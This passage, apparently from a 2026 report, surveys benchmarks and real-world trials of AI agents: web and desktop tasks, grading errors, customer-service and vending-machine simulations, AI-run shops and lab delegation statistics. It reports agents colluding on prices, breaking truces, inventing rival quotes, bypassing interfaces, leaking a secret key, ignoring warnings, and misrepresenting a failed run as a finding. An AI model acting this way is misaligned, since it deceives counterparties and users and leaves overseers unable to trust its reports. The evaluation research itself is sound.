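WebArena, from 2023, applies the same approach to the web. Its 812 tasks take place on working copies of common kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. Because researchers host the copies, they can restore every post and order before the next test. The agent sees the page and clicks, types or moves between tabs. A script then checks the agent's written answer, the address of the page where it stopped, or the records it changed. People completed 78% of the tasks, and the best agent at launch, based on GPT-4, completed 14%.

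Unlike copies of websites, live websites can change their layout and may try to block bots. Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, therefore tests agents on live websites, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. A script that checks a site's final state wouldn't keep working on a site someone else controls, so people or a language model judge the run instead. The benchmark's automatic judge lists the task's requirements, picks out the important screenshots and decides whether the agent met them all. At launch, the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed about 61% of the tasks, according to human judges.

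Neither benchmark appears in OpenAI's published computer-use scores for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used the related Mind2Web to measure speed, and reports that Astra with an updated harness finishes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Odysseys tests agents on longer web tasks, each spread over several sites. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that it gives credit for individual requirements along the way. They note that early searches and choices of page in such tasks affect much later actions. This makes the tasks long by Wang and colleagues' definition.

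### Questions that are hard to answer and easy to check

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Each of its 1,266 questions has a short answer, which the question's writer chose first. In an invented example, a writer might start with a little-known novel and ask for its title, giving only the decade it was published, the author's former profession and the town where a minor character was born. Many books fit any one clue, so the agent may have to search through hundreds of pages. But anyone given the title can check the clues in a few minutes, and the grader only has to compare the agent's answer with the stored one.

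In a web search test, the agent starts with a question and tools to search and open pages. It can look up any information, and it doesn't have to leave anything in a particular state. When OpenAI released BrowseComp, one such test, in April 2025, its Deep Research agent answered 51.5% of the questions correctly. People who tried the questions without AI help solved 29% and mostly gave up on the rest after two hours.

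GPT-6 Astra now answers 91.5% of the questions. R&D World lists 93.3% for a team of agents running Claude Mythos 5, compared with 88.0% for a single agent. Several agents can follow different clues at once, so a team's score measures something different from one agent's ability to keep track of a long search.

These scores measure only a narrow kind of research. Someone who asks an agent which pension to choose needs it to weigh conflicting sources and notice what is missing, and comparing its answer with a stored one can't show whether it did that well. BrowseComp also gives no credit for a different answer that fits all the clues, even if the reasoning behind it is correct.

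### Time horizons for computer control

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its 2025 comparison of fields found that horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. A rough updated estimate, using the strict score, therefore puts their 50% horizons below 45 minutes. METR had estimated the slightly older Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks at 12 hours, at least sixteen times longer.

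By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 41.7% on tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, so its horizon was probably below 1.6 hours. Recent models' software horizons had by then reached about a working week. The gap may be a factor of 25 or more, though this estimate doesn't come from a fitted curve. A strict pass also requires passing every checkpoint, which may be harder than passing METR's tasks.

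The time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for agents less well in computer control than in software. Among tasks that take a skilled person under 30 minutes, XLANG Lab found that only 11% were easy for agents, meaning an average partial score above 0.7, while agents averaged below 0.3 on 44%. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks. XLANG Lab concludes that trends from software tasks transfer only partially to computer control.

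### How often the checker is wrong

The scores above all depend on scripts and judges that make mistakes. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models examined the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from each run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

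| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Task completed but marked failed | Broken task | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In WebArena, a script compares the agent's answer with stored text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. In OSWorld, the scripts rejected valid solutions that their writers hadn't foreseen. One OSWorld task was to find the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery. AssistantBench uses the live web, where one agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a robot check from another.

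WorkArena checks specific records and fields in a business program, and the audit found no mistakes in its 24 verdicts. This is encouraging for tasks whose results fit neatly into a database, but many tasks produce results that don't.

With so few runs, the figures for single benchmarks are very uncertain, and even the overall 15.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Reviewers also often disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four reviewed, the share of verdicts each considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 of the wrongly failed runs, instead of 14 and 10.

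The audit's error rate would add back 17.5% of an agent's failures, which is 7 percentage points for an agent that scores 60% on OSWorld but less than 2 points for one that scores 90%. The rate probably rises as agents improve, though, because even a very good agent can't pass a broken task without cheating. Differences of a point or two at the top of the OSWorld table may therefore be due more to the remaining faults than to the agents' abilities.

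These corrections can only raise scores, because Dong and colleagues did not review any passes. A checker can also pass bad work. In an example from XLANG Lab, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the script checks only the stops along the way, so an agent could pass with a driving route. Before releasing OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab used people, generated tests and trial runs by strong agents to look for both kinds of error, and it revised or removed tasks that remained unclear. But it acknowledges in the limitations section that agents may learn to exploit the simulated websites over time.

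### Leaked answers, shortcuts and model judges

An agent with web access can find a test's answers online if somebody has posted a BrowseComp question with its answer or published a guide to a benchmark's tasks. Developers can also train a model on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. Dong and colleagues recommend blocking outside sites when a test runs on copied websites. That isn't possible for BrowseComp because it tests web searching, so they suggest dating the questions and logging every source an agent opens.

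Another difficulty is that "computer control" can mean typing commands instead of working through the screen. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, program interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those and the screen. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can use shell commands as well as the mouse and keyboard, whereas the main published results for OSWorld 2.0 typically come from agents that use the screen alone.

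Whether these shortcuts are a fault depends on what the score is for. A user who wants a spreadsheet updated may not care how the agent does it. But if the agent will have to use an old insurance portal that only works through its on-screen interface, a score earned with shell commands is misleading. Shortcuts can also damage the result. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below.

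Language models can make mistakes when they judge an agent's work. The automatic judge's verdicts for Online-Mind2Web match people's about 85% of the time. An agent might apply a price filter, lose it when the page reloads, and stop at a list of products that looks right. A judge that sees only a few of the screenshots can easily accept this as finished. For OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab tested each judging prompt on correct results and on wrong results that resembled them. No task gets more than half its marks from a model.

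Published scores still use different judges. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic used Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* tests, Qwen 3.7-Plus did the tasks, played the user and judged the results. If it misunderstood a requirement while working, it could make the same mistake when judging.

### What the final state doesn't show

Even a perfect final-state checker tests only whether the user's goal holds at the end (G in the notation of Wang and colleagues). Users also want the agent to respect conditions along the way (I) and to take only authorised actions (𝒜), which the checker doesn't test.

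XLANG Lab added checks for side effects to some of its tasks and found several problems that a check for only the uploaded project or the finished file would have missed. One agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site, as asked, but left a secret access key in one of the files. Another had about 398 MB of disk space left and filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio for a mixing task. A third met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly forced the office program to close and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

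XLANG Lab also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for signs that the agent had bypassed the user interface. It found such signs in about a third of the runs, and in about 14% the agent extracted hidden data from an application. These figures don't measure whether the agent caused harm. Reading a price from a page's underlying code may be harmless, but using the same technique to skip a confirmation screen could cost the user money. Separate safety experiments test agents in situations chosen to provoke harmful actions.

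Researchers can detect some harm from the final state, if they think to look for it. For example, a script can search an uploaded project for secret keys. But if an agent sends a private file to the wrong person and then deletes the sent message, the mailbox looks normal at the end, and only a record of the whole run would reveal the mistake.

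## Trading trials: customer service, shopping and running a shop

In most tests of computer control, an agent works alone with a machine. In trading, it also deals with another party, who may withhold information, change their mind or try to get something for nothing, and it must follow rules about what it may agree to. Agents now handle most of the simpler simulated customer-service requests, and the best ones earn a profit in a simulated business. They have done worse in real shops. A set of office vending machines stopped losing money after its owners added better models, tools and procedures, but a San Francisco boutique was still losing money in September 2026.

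### A customer with a water bottle to return

*τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), became a standard test of customer service. Each task has a database of orders or flight bookings, a written policy, and a customer played by a language model. The agent reads the policy, talks to the customer, and uses tools to look up or change records. It can't see the instructions given to the customer. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

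In one retail task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't have both. Under the private instructions, Davis then prefers whichever option saves more and wants to know both amounts. The agent has to notice the rule, work out what each option saves, report both amounts ($54.04 and $41.64), and return the bottle without changing anything else.

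A script then checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that both figures appear in the agent's messages. The agent scores zero if either check fails. As in the desktop tests, an agent can break the rules and still pass, for instance by returning the bottle before Davis has confirmed.

### Succeeding every time

Developers of coding agents often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits work where software can pick out the successful attempt. An agent serving a customer usually gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

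Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%, while its pass@8 is practically 100%. To estimate pass^k for a task from n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded, the formula is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If three out of four attempts succeeded, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

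Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always completes 90% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. The second is much easier to use in practice, because its operator can learn which requests to send to a person.

GPT-4o, the best model at launch, fell between these extremes. It succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but the measured figure was just under 25%. It must therefore have completed some tasks fairly reliably and others rarely. METR saw the same pattern when agents repeated its programming tasks.

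### From two domains to banking and voice

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 35%. Removing the policy from its instructions lowered this by 22 percentage points, but lowered its retail score by only 4. Yao and colleagues suggest that most of its retail successes came from common sense rather than the policy document, so a good retail score was weak evidence that an agent would follow a shop's rules. They read 36 failed retail runs and found that in 55%, the agent filled in a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it made a wrong decision under the rules, and in 19% it dealt with only part of the request.

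τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to Barres. The first added technical support for mobile phones, in which the customer has tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. The agent can't change a setting on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. τ³-bench added spoken conversations and tasks that require searching a company's documents.

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, according to *τ-Voice*. Agents that spoke with the customer completed 31 to 51%, even with clear audio. Sierra, the company behind τ³-bench, reports that scores on its banking tasks could still rise by about 63 points, which puts the best score near 37%. Sierra was then comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, so newer models may do better. Sierra also found that some models take nine times as long as others with similar accuracy,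 and that some lower-scoring models are much more consistent when they repeat a task.

*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that even after revisions the original contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer, and that its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance. In December 2025 Princeton University withdrew one agent's results from its leaderboard because the examples in the agent's instructions included questions from the test (Princeton HAL, *TAU-bench Airline*).

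### A year in charge of a vending machine

τ-bench allows an agent at most 30 actions per customer-service conversation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) instead tests what happens when each decision is easy but the work goes on for months. Their company, Andon Labs, gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charged them $2 a day.

The agent searches the web for wholesalers and emails them an order, and the goods reach its storage a few days later. It then tells a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Once a day, the simulation works out sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. Each product has a reference price and an elasticity, which determines how fast sales fall as the price rises. If the elasticity of a drink were −1.5, for example,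 charging 20% above its reference price would cut sales by 30%.

A run lasts for up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person tried the task for five hours:

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
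| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average comes from five uneven runs. In the best one, it tracked the sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person never noticed. In two others, it made no profit.

The failures usually began on the day a delivery was due. A supplier's email gave the expected date, and that morning the agent assumed the goods were already in storage and tried to restock, although the delivery might not arrive until later in the day. When the restocking failed, a person would probably have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents went off on tangents and rarely recovered.

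In the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it had closed the business. When it kept being charged the $2 daily fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. When prompted to continue, it insisted that the business was dead. It finished with a net worth of $476, its starting money less twelve daily fees. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and then emailed the supplier every day with growing demands, eventually giving it one second to pay $30,926.50. An o3-mini agent began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which did nothing, and carried on for about 1,300 messages. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It eventually reread an old email, noticed that it had tried to restock before the delivery, and started selling again.

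Backlund and Petersson checked whether these breakdowns came from how much text was in the context. The harness gave each agent only the latest 30,000 tokens, plus tools for keeping notes. Across nine models, the day the context filled up had almost no correlation (0.17) with the day sales stopped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer memory than with a shorter one. These results are good evidence against a growing context as the main cause, but weaker evidence against forgetting, because the harness drops old messages to make room for new ones once the context is full. Forgetting isn't needed to explain the delivery mistakes, though, because the agent had misread an email it could still see.

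### Suppliers that cheat and rivals that collude

Vending-Bench 2 makes the business less orderly, with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. Each run covers a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. The best result in late July 2026 was an average of $11,182 by Claude Opus 5, according to TechFeed, with runs of 60 to 100 million tokens. That is 22 times the starting money but about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make, which nobody has earned in the simulation.

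A version called the Arena puts several agents in the same place, each with its own machine and able to email, trade with and pay the others. In a round in July, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol got ahead. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol undercut them by charging $2.14.

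Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also made up rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It noted that fixing prices could violate American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Over six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 therefore saved about $108 per run on refunds compared with Sol, much less than the $400 it lost by.

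This misconduct doesn't rise steadily with ability. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and also earned less. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported a return of deceptive bargaining, and cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The instructions matter because they tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. An agent with a more ordinary brief might behave better, but many businesses would be tempted to give similar instructions.

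A final balance also shows little about why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026) makes this criticism of shop-running tests, which now include simulated supermarkets and online stores, and scores different parts of the business separately.

### Project Vend: a real shop in an office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic describes the agent, nicknamed Claudius, as a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with web search, email, notes and control over prices. Customers wrote to it on Slack, a chat program. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as its wholesaler, so even this trial was partly staged.

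The shop lost money. OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss over the month at more than $200, though the entry's summary is AI-generated. The steepest loss came when the agent bought tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave away a cube and a bag of chips. Customers persuaded it to issue discount codes, including 25% off for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. After a customer pointed this out, the agent announced an end to the codes, but it brought them back within days. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

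For a time, the agent told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment service Venmo. At the end of March it said it had talked to an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

Anthropic made many changes at once for the second phase, according to its *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, ran the shop. The agent got software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment through a link before ordering anything. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person approved every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

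Anthropic thinks forcing the agent to follow procedures was among the most effective changes. The agent had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before giving a quote. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic. Adding a separate agent for T-shirts and other branded goods also helped, perhaps because the two agents' jobs hardly overlapped.

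Adding a "chief executive" agent to impose discipline on the shopkeeper probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which give up the full price of a sale. The chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

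Because the changes overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed. The newer models may explain much of the improvement, and so may the customers, who had grown tired of pushing for bargains. The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which is illegal under a 1958 US law, until an employee stepped in.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the setup in their newsroom. The agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The reporters persuaded the shopkeeper to give away its stock, and the business went bankrupt. The shop had become profitable in the second phase, when it sold to Anthropic's staff, but the changes did not protect it from customers determined to exploit it.

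### Shops with rent and staff

Andon Labs had agents running seven real vending machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Within another year it had moved on to stores and cafés, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a profit. Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants and hired staff at $22 to $24 an hour.

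The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that a shop run by an AI agent lost $13,000 in its first weeks. The agent kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its mistakes with the staff schedule closed the shop for three days. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August the agent fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the staff policy it had written. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble with stock. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

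By September, the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes the news site SFGate. Sales were well below the cost of running the model. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, unless sales were much better than visitors saw, because five months' rent comes to $37,500 before wages and model costs. One clerk described the job as "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist.

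### Where the simulation and the shops agreed

Agents made the same kinds of mistakes in the real shop as in the simulation. They lost track of facts they had recorded or could have checked, such as a delivery date or a staff policy. They also formed false beliefs that lasted for hours or days, such as that the business had closed or that an invented employee was real. Newer models did better in both settings.

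Customers in the original Vending-Bench responded to prices but couldn't haggle, so it didn't test for the most expensive weakness of the real shop in Project Vend, where Claude models gave away too much. In the later Arena simulation, Opus 5 did the opposite and refused almost every refund. Different models and instructions could explain the contrast, but a simulated run is still a poor guide to whether an agent will treat real customers too generously or too harshly.

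A simulated profit also doesn't carry over to a real business. The first simulated machine cost $2 a day to operate, while the rent at Andon Market is about $250 a day. An agent can cover $2 by selling a few cans of drink, but to cover $250 it has to choose things that people on that street want to buy, which Luna hasn't managed to do.

### Agents as buyers

Consumer agents such as Muse and Dots are more likely to buy than to sell. For them, a poor choice that nobody notices is a greater danger than a dramatic breakdown. Later incident reports cover purchases that users never wanted.

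Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in 2025, simulates both sides of a market. Each customer's agent has a request, such as a meal with particular dishes, and searches for suitable businesses. The businesses' agents answer questions and make offers, and the customer's agent picks one and pays. Strong models came close to the best available result when the search showed them the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All of the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

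Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how a shop's layout affects an agent's choice. They built an imitation shopping site and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure the separate effect of each. The models they first tested all favoured the top row but preferred different columns. Agents were less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose one endorsed by the site. When another agent made small changes to a product's description to suit the buying agents, the product's seller gained a substantial share of sales.

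The ticket-buying agent could take the first train that met its instructions, at £58, and satisfy every condition the user had set, even if the £48 train was further down the page. A harness could reduce the advantage of sellers who reply quickly by waiting for several offers and shuffling them before the model sees them. The model might still prefer the offer at the top, but sellers could not control which offer that was.

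## Records of real work given to agents

Agents finish less of people's actual work on their own than timed tests would suggest. According to METR's figures, by the autumn of 2026 agents succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a person a working week. OpenAI's researchers were getting roughly the same success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Some of the difference comes from what each figure counts, but some appears to be a real drop in performance on work that nobody prepared for an agent.

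### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures agents' success inside its research organisation. After an agent works on a task, such as finding out why a researcher's experiment crashed, a classifier that is itself an AI agent examines the session and judges whether the work succeeded. The measure of a task's difficulty is an estimate of how long a person would have taken, so a bad estimate can put a one-hour task in the four-hour group. The September charts left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. That probably favours work with a clear result, such as a program that either runs or doesn't, and may make the agents look better than they are.

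OpenAI published a second report with the same main title on 18 November, using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%.

The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers.

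With a spread that wide, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers divided their requests equally between those two kinds of work, agents would finish 52% of them. With three monitoring tasks for every coding task, they would finish about 66%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, and they appear to have done so, based on its September data. In January, research and infrastructure code made up the largest share of the agents' output, but by August monitoring and technical help had grown notably. The doubling since March is therefore probably due to both better agents and a change in the tasks they were given.

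Finishing a task without intervention is also a stricter standard than finishing it at all. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. (OpenAI's bands refer to human time, although Fortune (2026) describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.) An intervention might be a small correction that a human colleague would also need. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the 35% measures how often the system succeeds without the human direction that the goal allows.

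An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If a task would take a researcher three hours and an agent finishes it 46% of the time, delegating it saves an average of 1.4 hours, less the time spent writing the request and checking the result. For a six-hour task at 35%, the same calculation gives 2.1 hours. Delegation can save more time on the longer task even though the agent fails more often, provided that checking is quick and a failed attempt does no damage.

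OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents worthwhile. The median researcher's agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Researchers interviewed for the same report still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

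### Google and Anthropic count different things

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI.

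| Company | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks finished without intervention | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | about 12% |
| Anthropic | Research and development work, weighted by human time, that Claude led | 26% |

These figures can't be used to rank the three companies' agents. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that somebody chose to give an agent, which excludes most of the work people thought unsuitable. Google's figure counts a change as needing a human whether the person rewrote the code or only guided the agent. In Anthropic's figure, "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. All three figures show that people remain involved in most of the work.

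### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

The most careful trial outside the big laboratories comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho tested AI on tasks Ho does at work, and it failed all of them. Ho criticised benchmarks for testing what is easy to measure, which may not be what makes a job difficult.

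In a larger trial in October, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

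Epoch's staff then graded the work by hand against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The desktop tests showed the same gap between getting most of the details right and finishing the job.

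The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They made their worst mistakes when they had to judge what a result meant. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person checking only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

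Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

That is good evidence that agents working unattended can't yet replace Epoch's staff. It is weaker evidence about how useful they would be to somebody who reads their drafts, since a new employee's first attempt would often get comments too. The selection of tasks also hides some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents can do, the trial will keep showing that agents fall short.

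### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to paid work. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, most of them from online freelancing platforms, each with the client's brief and the work that a human freelancer delivered. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the October 2025 launch results, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Poor quality was the most common reason for rejection, followed by incomplete work.

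Every model in Epoch's autumn trials is newer than those agents, so the 2.5% is a year-old baseline and probably well below what agents can do now. But it does show how misleading test scores could be at the time. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at three and a half hours, and anyone who took that as a guide to freelance work in general would have expected far too much of agents.

### Are real horizons tens of times shorter?

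Naam uses the companies' records to challenge forecasts that extend METR's chart. The comparison is between 80% horizons, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Naam estimates a METR-style horizon from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. For the models behind the company data, this estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 177 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

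The 12 minutes can be checked roughly against OpenAI's published percentages. Applying METR's formula to the two length bands, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve drawn through two points is unreliable, and the 80% figures come from extending it far below the shortest task in the data. But the 16-minute figure is close to Naam's estimate, so that half of the comparison looks sound.

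The benchmark half is weaker, because nobody measured the 26.7 hours. METR's figures implied an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If that horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, as the 50% horizon reportedly has, it would have reached about five and a half hours by October. That is 27 times Naam's 12 minutes, which is reasonably close to the factor of 33 but far below the factor of 133.

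Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The table also shows slow growth at 80%, over a longer period. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The gap between METR's horizon of a working week and OpenAI's of about two hours is also smaller at 50% than at 80%, at a factor of about 18. Naam's numbers are therefore more useful as a warning to people who need reliable agents than as evidence of how fast agents are gaining ability.

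Several differences between the two kinds of data would produce a gap even if the agents performed equally well on both. For example, METR's testers do not already know the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who does, the same work could count as four hours in METR's data and one hour in OpenAI's.

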